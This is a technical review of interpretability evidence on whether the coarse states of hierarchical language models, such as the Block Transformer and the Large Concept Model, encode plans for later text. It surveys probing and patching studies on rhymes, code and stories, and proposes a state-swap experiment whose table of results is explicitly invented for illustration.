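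Such a loss can easily do harm: in ConceptLM's ablation, perplexity rose from 12.64 to 13.21 with the concept loss but without the loss that trains the codebooks. Ho and colleagues suggest using the vectors of an existing text encoder as targets. The LCM does this with SONAR, but it also inherits SONAR's fragility.

### What each objective puts in the coarse state

The missed train shows how differently these objectives shape the coarse state:

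| Objective | Best output if the taxi and the bench are equally likely | Where the choice is made |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | The midpoint of the two vectors | Left to a decoder that expects a single sentence |
| Diffusion or energy score | One of the two vectors, at random | In the coarse level, before any words |
| Token loss through the decoder | Any vector that lets the decoder write either sentence | In the fine decoder, word by word |
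| ConceptLM's combined loss | A blend that also helps to predict the tokens | In the fine decoder, with access to earlier tokens |

Diffusion comes closest to planning in the everyday sense, because the LCM determines the content of a sentence, on average 19 tokens long, before the decoder writes the first word. But this plan covers only the next unit, so it doesn't count towards the planning horizon. If the model samples the vector for "She had three reasons.", the objective doesn't require that vector to encode the reasons. The model can compute them later, when it receives the vector as input.

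A predicted vector could still contain more than its target. In SONAR-LLM, for example, the training loss doesn't penalize information about later sentences as long as the decoder ignores it. But, as in the strict two-level design, such information is more likely to be in the coarse model's inner layers.

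## What the coarse states contain when they are read out

The Block Transformer, which has no bypass, provides the most direct published evidence of what a coarse state contains. Ho and colleagues examined states from their largest model and concluded that these states compress the earlier text "rather than outlining the next block".

### Nearest tokens in the Block Transformer

In the fine decoder's input, the state's two prefix vectors come before ordinary token embeddings, so the two can be compared. Ho and colleagues took random short passages from the Pile and listed the three vocabulary items whose embeddings were closest to each prefix vector.

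The table shows the results for a passage about a medieval Jewish community. It leaves out duplicates that differ only in spacing or capital letters.

| Block just read | Block to write next | Nearest to first prefix vector | Nearest to second prefix vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| the medieval Jewish community | , who were not | and / , / the | community |
| , who were not | allowed to bury their | the / and / . | not / were / are |
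| allowed to bury their | dead within the city | maybe / LOSS / and | their |
| dead within the city | , would take bodies | LOSS / removed / otten | city |
| , would take bodies | – | deteriorated / iding / pped | body / bodies |

After "dead within the city", the next block the fine decoder has to produce is ", would take bodies". The items nearest to the first prefix vector are "LOSS", "removed" and the fragment "otten". Those nearest to the second are all forms of "city", the last token read. None of these items appears in the next block.

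Almost all the published examples follow this pattern. The second vector's list often includes words related to the last token, such as "km" after "miles", and sometimes includes the token before it, such as "without" after "without having".

The second prefix vector resembles the last token probably because of its position. An ordinary transformer predicts each new token at the position of the token before it. In the fine decoder, the second prefix vector occupies that position when the model predicts the first token of a block, so a copy of the last token supplies input that would otherwise be missing.

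Ho and colleagues suggest that the first prefix vector mainly carries global context, partly because its nearest tokens are unreadable. This is weak evidence, since a vector can be unreadable for many reasons. It is also easy to see a theme in the tokens where there is none. "LOSS", "removed" and "deteriorated" might seem to reflect the topic of the burial passage, but a passage listing fares and journey times produced "fiercely" and "foe".

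### What nearest-token matching can miss

The published examples cover only a few dozen states, and Ho and colleagues did not count how often the nearest tokens came from the next block or compare this with chance. A more basic limit is that the method compares the prefix vectors with the fine decoder's input embeddings, while the decoder makes its predictions 12 layers later through a separate output layer. A prefix vector could therefore contain a forecast that those layers can turn into a prediction, even if the vector does not resemble the embedding of the predicted word.

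A vector's nearest tokens may reveal little about its effect. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) trained prompt vectors that made GPT-2 perform a classification task when placed next to its input. They added a second loss that pulled the vectors towards the embeddings of an unrelated text. On a film-review task, the nearest tokens then had a 98% overlap with the unrelated text, while accuracy fell only from 92.4% to 91.9%.

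Khashabi and colleagues deliberately trained for this mismatch, whereas the Block Transformer was trained without any such loss. The effect was also weaker for short prompts. With four vectors, they could not raise the overlap above 60% without losing accuracy, and the Block Transformer has only two. The experiment therefore doesn't suggest that the match with "city" is an accident, but it does show that a vector near "city" can also carry information that no list of nearest tokens would reveal.

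Nearest-token matching can miss many interpretable vectors, judging by a study of image inputs. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) examined 15 models that convert pieces of an image into vectors for a language model. Nearest-token matching gave an interpretable description for 32% of the vectors. When the vectors were instead compared with the language model's internal vectors for words in about 3 million image captions, 68% were interpretable, as judged by GPT-5.

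One could adapt this method to the Block Transformer by comparing coarse states with each other. A researcher would store the states from many texts, find the stored states nearest to a new one, and compare the text before and after each block boundary. If the texts matched only in the last few tokens before the boundary, the states would be mostly records of local text. If the wording before the boundary differed but the text two or three blocks later was similar, this would favour the plan account.

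The model's design also limits Ho and colleagues' conclusion. The fine decoder has only the coarse state when it predicts the first token of a block, so if that state held no information about the block, the decoder could only predict the token from general word frequencies.

Even so, the coarse model may not have already made the prediction. The state after "dead within the city" might encode that a comma is likely, or it might encode "city" and the subject of the sentence, from which the fine decoder's 12 layers then compute that a comma is likely. Either state could support an equally good prediction, so we can't tell from the loss which one the coarse model produces. The nearest-token results fit the second possibility better.

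### Attention and exact details

Ho and colleagues also plotted the attention weights and found that later tokens in a block attend strongly to the prefix vectors, especially the first. They take this as further evidence that the first vector holds global context.

Another plausible explanation is that the first prefix vector attracts attention because it always occupies the first position in the fine decoder. Transformers often give a large share of their attention to the first position in a sequence, even when it contains nothing important. Ho and colleagues found this pattern in their coarse model, where attention concentrates on the first block. Replacing the prefix vector with its average over many texts could test this explanation. If the vector carries global context, predictions should get clearly worse.

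The retrieval test is better evidence because it measures what the model can do with the state. Ho and colleagues inserted a seven-digit number at a random point in about 2,000 tokens of Paul Graham's essays, in a sentence of the form "The special magic {city} number is: {number}", and then asked the model for it. When the prompt repeated the wording of the inserted sentence, the larger Block Transformers answered almost perfectly.

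The digits can reach the fine decoder only through coarse states, so those states must contain exact information about text the model is about to write. If the usual pattern held, the nearest token to the second prefix vector would be the last token of the prompt, and the list would not reveal the number. Nearest-token matching could therefore miss the content of the next block.

The coarse model can retrieve the number when it reaches the question by attending to the block where the number appeared, so the result does not show that every state in between contains it. A readout taken a few blocks before the question might find nothing, even though the model could still recall the number perfectly.

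### Vectors trained to reconstruct or to anticipate

*Let's Predict Sentence by Sentence* (Hwang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025; not the H-Net group) compares two ways to train sentence vectors. It starts from GPT-2 and uses problems with written solutions, in which each step is a sentence or a short expression.

1. For a *reconstructing* vector, the encoder reads one step, and the decoder has to write the same step from the vector.
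2. For an *anticipating* vector, the encoder reads the question and all steps so far, and the decoder has to write the next step.
3. A variant of the anticipating vector adds a contrastive loss that pulls it towards the reconstructing vector of the correct next step.

The reconstructing vectors preserved the wording almost perfectly. The decoder restored between 98.5% and 100% of unseen steps exactly, depending on the task.

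Hwang, Jeon and colleagues then trained a coarse model to read the question and the vectors of earlier steps and predict a vector for the next step. Like SONAR-LLM, it is trained with a loss on the words that a frozen decoder assigns to the predicted vector, along with a contrastive loss. When solving a problem, the model can either decode each vector into text and encode that text again, or use the vector directly as its next input.

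The four tasks are ProsQA (logical deduction with misleading branches), CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions), GSM8K (school mathematics) and Blocksworld (finding a sequence of moves that rearranges seven blocks). The table gives the percentage of correct final answers. In the "hybrid" rows, the model takes reconstructing vectors as input and predicts anticipating ones. Coconut is an earlier method that feeds a model's last internal vector back in as input.

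| Model | Passed between steps | ProsQA | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K | Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, answer only | – | 76.7 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 36.8 |
| GPT-2, written steps | Text | 77.5 | 35.7 | 43.4 | 84.3 |
| Reconstructing | Text | 83.6 | 28.5 | 38.9 | 32.9 |
| Anticipating | Text | 91.4 | 35.2 | 39.0 | 70.0 |
| Anticipating, contrastive | Text | 79.8 | 40.3 | 37.1 | 76.3 |
| Hybrid | Text | 83.8 | 34.9 | 40.3 | 67.1 |
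| Coconut | Vectors | 97.0 | 34.0 | 34.1 | 37.9 |
| Reconstructing | Vectors | 86.0 | 27.5 | 29.6 | 30.8 |
| Anticipating | Vectors | 92.6 | 37.0 | 37.4 | 70.5 |
| Anticipating, contrastive | Vectors | 81.6 | 35.5 | 38.3 | 80.8 |
| Hybrid | Vectors | 85.4 | 33.6 | 29.3 | 52.4 |

The plain anticipating vectors beat the reconstructing ones in all eight comparisons, though once by only 0.1 points. The contrastive variant did worse than the reconstructing vectors on ProsQA in both modes and on GSM8K when the model passed text between steps, so the paper's claim that anticipating vectors "consistently outperform" the others is too strong for that variant.

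Small differences in the table mean little, because three of the test sets have only 380 to 611 problems and each score is the best that any saved version of the model achieved on the test set. But the gap on Blocksworld is far too large to explain this way. The reconstructing vectors restored every Blocksworld step exactly, yet a model that reasoned with them did worse than GPT-2 without any steps. Exact reconstruction of a sentence therefore doesn't guarantee that its vector is a good basis for continuing.

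One possible reason is that the anticipating encoder reads the question and all earlier steps, so its vectors can keep a running record of where the blocks are. The hybrid helps test this because each of its input vectors describes only one step. With text between steps, changing only the predicted vectors from reconstructing to anticipating raised the Blocksworld score from 32.9% to 67.1%. Using anticipating vectors for both input and output raised it to 70.0%, so most of the gain came from the output vectors.

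The most likely explanation is how the decoder handles uncertainty. A reconstructing decoder always received the exact step in training, so it may handle a prediction between two possible steps badly (SONAR's fragile vectors have a similar problem). An anticipating decoder has learned to write a sensible step even when several are possible. The ProsQA results fit this explanation. Hwang, Jeon and colleagues suggest that tracking several possibilities at once helps on this task, and that the contrastive loss hurts performance there by tying the vector to a single step.

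None of this extends beyond the next step, which is still the only target of an anticipating vector. To look further ahead, one could train a second decoder to write the step after next from the same vector, and compare it with a decoder that writes that step from the text so far.

### SentenceLens

Hwang, Jeon and colleagues also introduced SentenceLens, which passes vectors from the coarse model's intermediate layers through the sentence decoder. This produces a readable sentence for each layer, even though the model was trained to produce decodable vectors only at its last layer.

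In one example, the question is why a hungry person would go fishing. Before the first step, layer 19 decodes to a sentence about eating and energy levels, and layer 22 to one about satisfying hunger. The final layer decodes to "If you are hungry, you are likely engaging in an activity that requires sustenance." Hwang, Jeon and colleagues describe this as a gradual shift in conceptual focus.

In another example, the question is why someone would take a bus to work, and the right answer is "commute". Layer 20 decodes to a sentence about commuting before the model has finished its first step. Hwang, Jeon and colleagues see this as the answer emerging early. But "commute" was the first of the five options in the question and is obviously associated with taking a bus to work, so the decoded sentence could reflect what the model had just read.

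For a third question, about hair loss, layer 19 decodes to a sentence about the energy the human body needs, which has little to do with hair. This could be an early stage of the model's reasoning, or the kind of general sentence the decoder produces when a vector contains very little information.

### How a fluent decoder can mislead

A sentence decoder almost always writes a specific sentence, even when its input is vague. Suppose a vector encodes only that the next paragraph describes a poetry conference. The decoder still has to write something after "held in", so it picks a city that often hosts conferences. The sentence then states both the city and the topic as fact, although only the topic came from the vector.

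In one example, Pochinkov and colleagues took a Llama model that was about to write a paragraph about a 2015 poetry conference in Toronto, and decoded its internal vectors at the preceding paragraph break in two ways. One decoder got the topic right but made up the details, producing text about a 2019 poetry conference in Cologne that marked a 35th anniversary. The other produced an event report with placeholders for the year, date, location and field.

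One way to separate the two sources is to compare the decoder's word probabilities with those it gives when it receives an average vector $\bar h$ and the same preceding words:

$$\log_2 \frac{p(x_j \mid x_1, \dots, x_{j-1}, h)}{p(x_j \mid x_1, \dots, x_{j-1}, \bar h)}.$$

Suppose the decoder gives "poetry" a probability of 60% with the real vector and 0.5% with the average one. The real vector then contributes about 6.9 bits of evidence for that word. If "Cologne" has a probability of 4% with either vector, the real vector contributes no evidence for it, and the decoder predicts the city without its help.

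Even a correct detail may come from the decoder or from the earlier text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested methods in which one language model describes another's internal vectors, using questions about facts such as a country's currency. With Llama-3.1-8B, a decoder trained for this purpose answered 64% correctly, and a method without training answered 38%. The same model also answered 64% correctly when it received only the original text. In further tests, when decoders had learned facts that the examined model had not, they often used those facts in their answers.

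A comparable baseline for SentenceLens would decode a sentence from the question alone, without using the coarse model's layers. Hwang, Jeon and colleagues don't report one, so their examples can't show how much the intermediate layers add.

### Paragraph breaks in ordinary transformers

Pochinkov and colleagues call their decoders ParaScopes. The SONAR version uses the linear map described in the background section to turn paragraph-break vectors into a sentence embedding, which SONAR's decoder converts to text. The "continuation" version copies the same vectors into a second run of the Llama model with an otherwise blank prompt, and the model generates text from there.

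For a baseline, the model received a blank prompt followed by the first few tokens of the real next paragraph. The table compares the decoded text with the paragraph the model originally wrote. "Shared details" means the two have at least some supporting facts in common. A dash means the paper's text gives no number.

| Source of the text | Similarity | Related subject or closer | Shared details |
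|---|---|---|---|
| Blank prompt | 0.20 | 4% | – |
| Continuation ParaScope | 0.43 | 43% | 15% |
| SONAR ParaScope | 0.55 | 76% | 3% |
| First 5 tokens revealed | 0.50 | – | 17% |
| First 10 tokens revealed | – | 51% | – |
| All earlier text | 0.82 | 99% | 79% |

The SONAR version identified the subject more often than ten tokens of the real paragraph did, but recovered far fewer details than five tokens did. This is roughly what to expect from an abstract idea of the next paragraph.

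The fragility of SONAR vectors might partly explain the low score for details. The continuation version recovered shared details five times as often from the same paragraph break, so a failed readout doesn't show that the information is absent.

Pochinkov and colleagues summarize their results as equivalent to five or more tokens of future text. This describes the amount of information, not how far ahead it reaches. The scores cover the whole paragraph, so knowing its first sentence could be enough for a good match. A fairer baseline than the blank prompt would be the same kind of linear map, trained to predict the next paragraph's SONAR vector from the previous paragraph's. This baseline might do quite well, because neighbouring paragraphs usually share a subject.

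An attempt to decode an outline of the whole document was less successful. Pochinkov and colleagues used the vectors just after the prompt, before the model had written anything. Of the decoded outlines, 54% were in a related subject area or closer, and at least 24% shared minimal details. But the prompts named the title and the topics to cover, so the model could match the subject without having planned the document. For an article about *Homo floresiensis*, an extinct human species, the decoded outline was about dinosaurs at the University of Leeds.

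The most informative experiments measure when information about the next paragraph appears in the model's states. Pochinkov and colleagues had Gemma-2-9B write about one topic and then another, and applied the continuation method at positions around the paragraph break. Across 20 pairs of topics, the decoded text's similarity to the second paragraph averaged 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it.

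This suggests that the model retrieves the next topic when it is needed. In a further test, when a paragraph break replaced the token five positions before the real break, the similarity to the second paragraph was 0.45. The information was already available, and the artificial break seems to have brought it into the current vector. But the low scores at ordinary tokens may be partly an artefact, because the method always inserts the vectors at a paragraph break, where vectors from other kinds of token may not work well.

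The same could easily happen in a two-level model. Its coarse model can attend to earlier units, so there is little need for every state to encode the topic of a distant paragraph. A researcher who samples boundaries at random might therefore miss the few where the state encodes information about upcoming new material.

Pochinkov and colleagues also mixed layers from two runs whose second topics were kidney disease and monster trucks. Layers 25 to 35 of the 42 had the greatest effect on which topic the decoded text followed. The output layer had a smaller effect, which they attribute to its influence on the first token. This result comes from a single pair of topics, but it supports looking for plans in the coarse model's inner layers as well as in the final coarse state.

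### Horizon and alternative continuations

*Internal Planning in Language Models* avoids text decoders and trained probes for future words. It measures how much information two sets of internal vectors share:

1. A network compresses all internal vectors from the prompt, except those of the last layer, into one code from a fixed list. Call this code $Z_{\text{prompt}}$.
2. Another network does the same for the last-layer vector from which the model picks a later token. Call this code $Z_\tau$, where $\tau = 0$ is the first generated token.
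3. Counting how often the codes occur together gives an estimate of their mutual information, $I(Z_{\text{prompt}}; Z_\tau)$, for each distance $\tau$.

The measure is divided by its highest value in each experiment, so it can be used to compare distances but not to determine the absolute amount of planning.

In text from a formal grammar, the information fell to about a fifth of its initial value by $\tau = 10$. The other main task was to find a path between two points in a network. In the shorter version of this task, the prompt's vectors carried more information about the second intermediate point than about the first. The model may have worked backwards from the goal, since the last step before it is often the easiest to identify. This is reasonable evidence that ordinary next-token training can produce states that carry information about text further ahead when the task requires it.

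The study also tested whether the model keeps track of solutions that it doesn't use. Each path-finding problem had two correct paths and one decoy, with no intermediate points in common. For problems that the model solved, the researchers compared the information about the unused correct path with the information about the decoy:

$$\frac{I(Z_{\text{prompt}}; Z_{\text{unused}})}{I(Z_{\text{prompt}}; Z_{\text{decoy}})}.$$

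| Task | Training | Ratio | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short paths | Next token | 7.60 | 92% |
| Short paths | Several tokens ahead | 6.29 | 88% |
| Long paths | Next token | 1.45 | 60% |
| Long paths | Several tokens ahead | 1.82 | 85% |

All four ratios are above 1, so the models distinguished the unused solution from the decoy. They may not have compared the two solutions, though, because a search backwards from the goal could mark both correct paths before the model selects one.

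Compressing the vectors into codes can discard information, so a low value may be due to the compression rather than the model. The codes also summarize nearly all layers and positions of the prompt, whereas a coarse state is a single vector and might lack information found somewhere in the prompt's vectors.

The horizon and branching results come only from the artificial tasks. On ordinary web text, the earlier vectors most informative about the model's next choices were those from the most recent 16 tokens and the last layers. Most of the information from those 16 tokens was in the last token. This resembles the strong trace of the last token read in the Block Transformer, but neither result rules out a weaker signal about distant text.

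### The missing studies of H-Net and BLT

Searches of preprints found no study that applied probes or sparse autoencoders to the coarse states of H-Net or the Byte Latent Transformer. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks an internal vector into a small number of active features that people can try to interpret.

*Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model*, like Hwang, Wang and Gu, bases its claims about meaningful units on the pictures of boundaries discussed earlier. These pictures don't show what information the coarse states carry.

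The bypasses in H-Net and BLT would make such a study harder, because the encoder's byte vectors may contain the same information as the coarse state. The surplus test could isolate the coarse model's contribution if it used those byte vectors as the baseline and text beyond the next unit as the target.

Even a clear improvement would not show whether the model uses the information. The same limitation applies to the line-break vectors that Ma and Rui tested in rhyming couplets.

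## Whether the coarse state controls later text

A probe can read information from a vector even if the network never uses that information. Hanna and Ameisen give the extreme example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, but the model needs no plan to count in twos. *Before the Choice* (2026) lists three reasons why a hidden state might reveal possible futures. The state may encode how things in the environment are related, the model may have worked out the consequences as it ran, or the probe may have learned to reconstruct them itself. Only the second is close to planning, and it counts as planning only if the model uses the result.

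The experiments below apply the use test to rhymes, grammar, code and stories in ordinary transformers, so they can't show what a coarse state does. They do set a standard of proof for claims about coarse states.

### Rhymes at the line break

Ma and Rui tested three model families. In the largest model of each, a probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme, but patching there redirected the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B. Both effects depended on model size. To measure the rhyme information, they compared the line-break probe with one at the first word of the second line. In Gemma-3, the line-break probe's advantage in accuracy grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, the advantage was indistinguishable from zero up to 8 billion parameters but clear in the largest models.

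This could happen without any planning. If the line break attends strongly to "fright", its vector will contain information about how that word sounds, whether or not the model later uses that information from that position.

For the patching experiment, Ma and Rui used pairs of prompts whose first lines ended differently, for example in "fright" and "fear". Both prompts also included the opening of the second line, "and hoped that", so the patch could affect only the words after it. In one successful case, the model continued with "someone would appear". The table shows how often the second line took the new rhyme when they replaced the vectors from all layers at one position:

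| Model | Patch at last word of first line | Patch at line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Gemma-3-12B did not rely on the line break, even though the probes had found rhyme information there too. The low rates in the other models may just be due to chance rhymes.

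When Ma and Rui patched Gemma-3-27B one layer at a time, the last word of the first line controlled the rhyme up to about layer 30, and the line break controlled it after that. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry most of the rhyme information from that word to the line break. Changing only what these heads copied redirected the rhyme in 57% of the lines, compared with 63% for replacing the whole line-break vector at the best layer. Changing random sets of heads had no effect.

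This is good evidence that Gemma-3-27B can use the line-break vector, although Ma and Rui note that a patched-in vector might have an effect that the original did not. It is weaker evidence of planning, because the heads may only move a record of the sound of "fright" to a more convenient place, and the model may select "night" only when it reaches the rhyme. Distinguishing the two would require checking whether the words before the rhyme lead up to it.

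Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) are more positive in *What's the plan?*, describing implicit planning as "a universal mechanism" after testing 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each pair of rhymes, they averaged a model's vectors over many first lines with each rhyme and subtracted one average from the other. Adding this difference at one position before the second line shifted that line's rhyme in models from all the families they tested.

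The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Maar and colleagues used whichever layer and position had the largest effect, and according to Ma and Rui, that position was the last word of the first line in most models. Making the vector for "fright" more like the one for "fear" changes the model's record of the first line, so the rhyme would change with or without a plan.

A second test by Maar and colleagues is better evidence. They removed the first line and the last word of the second line, then had each model fill in the missing word. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. The earlier words in the second line therefore already made that rhyme more likely, though this might be partly because the two lines shared a topic.

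An experiment in *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) would adapt well to two-level models. It used pairs of poems that were identical until the last word of the third line, where each poem had a different rhyme word. Jacopin replaced Gemma 2 2B's line-break vectors in every layer with those from the other poem, and the model then wrote the fourth line. The other poem's rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could be due to chance. But the other poem's rhyme word became the first word of the new line 33 times, compared with 4 without the replacement.

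Steering the line break towards a chosen word had a much stronger effect of the same kind. In one set of runs, the line began with that word in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme did not change to match it. A typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out", starts with the chosen word and keeps the poem's original rhyme.

If a coarse state only supported the next unit, patching it would likewise change the next words but nothing further on. However, Jacopin's models had at most 2.6 billion parameters, and Gemma 2 2B wrote the expected rhyme in only 28% of lines without the patch. Larger models may behave differently, as Gemma-3-27B does.

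### Words that prepare for a planned word

Hanna and Ameisen studied planning over a shorter distance in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One prompt was "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". They used transcoders, auxiliary networks that split a layer's computation into features people can try to interpret, and found features for "accountant" that were active before the model wrote "an".

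Hanna and Ameisen then changed these features. Switching them off made "an" less likely where the model had correctly chosen it. Multiplying their activity by five made "an" more likely where the model had failed to choose it, while boosting random features did not. The effect was much weaker when all other features were held fixed, so "accountant" seems to influence the choice of article partly through other features. Only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" reliably, and the smallest models always wrote "a".

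This meets their definition of planning, because the representation of a later word influences an earlier one, but the plan covers only two words. In a Block Transformer, "an accountant" could fall within a single four-token block, so the fine decoder might do all of this planning by itself.

Hanna and Ameisen found much less in couplets. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for the original rhyme and boosted those for another. The larger models then wrote the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with an ordinary success rate of about 60%. To check whether the rest of the line had also changed to suit the new rhyme, they removed the last word from the steered and original lines and had the steered model complete both. The new rhyme was about equally likely in each case, so the earlier words in the steered lines did not lead up to it any better than those in the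 original lines.

The features also suggest that these models find a rhyme by detecting that the second line is about to end, then attending back to the end of the first line to retrieve its sound. They therefore mostly use information stored from earlier text, retrieving it when it is needed. The larger models occasionally planned a short phrase such as "in the night", but seldom a whole line.

Nainani and colleagues found some longer plans in code. They examined 60 short Python problems that the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B had solved. Their procedure identified planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and was inconclusive for the other 36. In one problem, the model had to sort pairs by their second element. At the word "sorted", a feature already promoted the "1" that the model would write 11 tokens later to select that element. When they suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket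 early and never wrote the "1".

Eleven tokens is almost three blocks of four, so a plan of this length in a Block Transformer would have to persist across more than one coarse state. However, the prompt asked the model to sort by "the second value", so the feature could partly reflect that instruction rather than a plan.

Before instruction tuning, Gemma-2-2B solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refines planning that already exists. The sample is small, and the comparison favours the tuned model because it had solved every problem in the set.

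Their procedure requires an effect on the next token, so it would also miss a plan that a coarse model's inner layers store for later use.

### Events in stories

A coarse plan might specify events rather than particular words. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, looked for this kind of information in 2,000 stories by four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters. Another language model marked the main events and labelled each by whether it changed a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world.

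At the end of an event, probes on the model's internal vectors could predict the types of at least the next four events better than guesses based on how often each type occurs overall. For the next event, they also beat predictors that used embeddings of the preceding text, but for later events they did not. Unresolved conflicts and existing relationships in the text could make certain types of event likely even if the model had not planned them.

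Jung and colleagues then took the direction that a probe used to predict changes in relationships and added it to OLMo-3.1-32B's internal vectors throughout each story. At the second-highest strength, the share of such events rose by 17 percentage points. Subtracting the direction lowered it by 24 points. Stronger steering had larger effects but made some stories repetitive or incoherent.

The same method failed in Gemma-4-31B, even though event types were easier to read from its vectors than from those of any other model in the study. In a pilot experiment, both adding and subtracting the direction reduced these events at high strengths, and much of the text broke down. The steering settings might be at fault, but this is another case where information could be read from the vectors without giving control over the text.

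Even the success in OLMo doesn't show that the state at one boundary determines later events, because Jung and colleagues steered the model at every step. Changing every coarse state in a two-level model would have the same drawback, since the whole story would change even if each state influenced only its own unit.

### Plan vectors in the Large Concept Model

The LCM's developers also tried giving a model an explicit plan. They split a large collection of text into paragraphs of fewer than ten sentences, about five on average, and used Llama-3.1-8B-IT to describe each paragraph's topic in at most one sentence. They then trained the Large Planning Concept Model (LPCM) to predict a special vector at the end of each paragraph, then a plan vector for what should come next, and then the sentences.

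The comparison model was a One-Tower LCM of the same size, trained on the same data for the same number of steps, but without the break and plan vectors. After fine-tuning, both models generated text, and Llama-3.1-8B-IT scored its coherence from 0 to 5 without access to the plans.

| Model | Coherence |
|---|---|
| LCM without plans | 2.74 ± 0.70 |
| LPCM | 2.82 ± 0.62 |

The difference is statistically significant at the 99.9% level but small, about an eighth of a standard deviation if the ± values are standard deviations. In a separate check, the judge's scores agreed only moderately with human scores (0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

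The same Llama model wrote the topic descriptions and judged the results. The LPCM was trained on about 320 million of these descriptions, so it may have picked up some of Llama's biases about how a text develops. A different judge, or human readers, would have made the comparison more convincing.

The paper reports no test of whether the text followed the plans. The LPCM's text could have become more coherent without following them, because the model learned from the break vectors where paragraphs end or because predicting topics was useful extra training. One test would be to replace the plan for a paragraph about volcanoes with a plan for one about bridges and check whether the paragraph changes subject. If it did, a single vector would be controlling several sentences.

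The paper's description of its training data is also ambiguous. It says that Llama described "each preceding segmented paragraph", which would make the topic a summary of what the model had just read. The rest of the paper treats the topic as a plan for the next paragraph, so this is probably loose wording. If it were literally true, the "plan" vectors would be trained to compress earlier text.

Even a successful test would not show that ordinary coarse states contain plans, because the LPCM learns its plans from Llama's descriptions and outputs them as extra steps, like an outline written before an essay.

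### Where a longer plan could persist

A Block Transformer replaces its coarse state after every block, so a plan for several blocks would have to reach the later blocks some other way.

Let $r_i^{(l)}$ be the coarse model's vector for block $i$ after layer $l$, with $r_i^{(0)}$ as the block's embedding. In the largest Block Transformer, which has 12 coarse layers, the coarse state and the cached keys and values are

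$$h_i = r_i^{(12)}, \qquad k_i^{(l)} = W_K^{(l)} r_i^{(l-1)}, \qquad v_i^{(l)} = W_V^{(l)} r_i^{(l-1)}, \qquad l = 1, \dots, 12,$$

leaving out normalization. The cache therefore comes from the block's embedding and the outputs of layers 1 to 11, and never from $h_i$.

Suppose a line of verse ends at a block boundary and its rhyme comes eight tokens later. The fine decoder writes the rhyme at the end of the second new block, using a coarse state computed after the first. A plan made at the line break to use "night" as the rhyme could affect that word through the wording of the first new block or through the keys and values cached at the line break.

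The coarse model might also recompute the rhyme after the first block, from its record of the previous line. A probe could then find "night" in both coarse states even though no plan had passed from one to the other. Hanna and Ameisen describe a similar mechanism in couplets, where the model retrieves the old rhyme when it has to produce a new one.

The same applies to Yu and colleagues' MEGABYTE. In Zhang's TurboMamba, the coarse model is a recurrent network, so a longer plan would have to persist in its recurrent state instead of a cache. That state also holds all the coarse model's other information about earlier text, so replacing it would change much more than the plan.

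### A state-swap test

Four searches of preprints found no experiment that swapped or steered the coarse states of a hierarchical language model. Experiments on ordinary transformers suggest how to design one.

Two stories start the same way, except that Marta packs a swimsuit in story A and skis in story B. The same few sentences follow in both, ending with "She locked the door and walked to the station." Neither story says where she is going, but A will probably continue at the seaside and B in the mountains.

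1. Run the model on both stories and store the coarse states and the cached keys and values for every block.
2. Continue story A, but replace either the coarse state or the cached keys and values at the last boundary with those from story B.
3. In one set of runs, let the model write the next block freely. In another, force it to write story A's original next block, such as "The train was late".
4. Record how the next block changes, then how often the following 20 blocks take Marta to the mountains.

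If the mountains appear with probability $p_A$ in story A, $p_B$ in story B and $p_{\text{swap}}$ after the swap, the share of the difference that the swap carries over is

$$T = \frac{p_{\text{swap}} - p_A}{p_B - p_A}.$$

A value of 0 means that the swap had no effect, and 1 means that the story continues as if it were B.

The table's results are invented to illustrate what each account predicts. Each percentage in it is the share of story A's continuations that reach the mountains. Without a swap, 5% of story A's continuations and 65% of story B's reach the mountains.

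| What the experimenter replaces | Next block | Compression account | Plan account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse state at the last boundary | Free | 8% | 17% |
| Coarse state at the last boundary | Forced | 5% | 5% |
| Cache at the last boundary | Forced | 8% | 35% |
| Cache at the block where Marta packs | Forced | 59% | 29% |

In the first row, the next block should change little on the compression account, because the two stories match just before the boundary. On the plan account, the next block may already lead towards the mountains, for example by mentioning snow on the line. If the next block changes a lot, later differences could follow from its wording alone.

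The second row must show no effect under either account, because the experimenter has fixed the next block, so it is a useful check on the software. Jacopin ran a similar check by patching a position where the two poems had identical vectors, and it exposed an error in an earlier version of the code.

The last two rows best distinguish the compression account from the plan account. If the model stores what Marta packed and retrieves it later, most of the effect should come from the block that mentions the skis. If it already represents a destination, replacing the cache at the last boundary should also change the destination in the story. In the invented results, $T$ for this swap is $(8-5)/(65-5) = 0.05$ under the compression account and $(35-5)/(65-5) = 0.5$ under the plan account.

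Even if the effect at the last boundary were large, the coarse model may have just copied "skis" forward, as Gemma-3-27B may copy the sound of "fright" to the line break. Using the method of Maar and colleagues, an experimenter could average the cached vectors over many stories that point to the mountains through different clues, such as climbing boots or an avalanche warning, and subtract the average for seaside stories. The individual objects should largely cancel out. If adding the remaining difference still made the later text place Marta in the mountains, a record of one particular object could not explain the effect.

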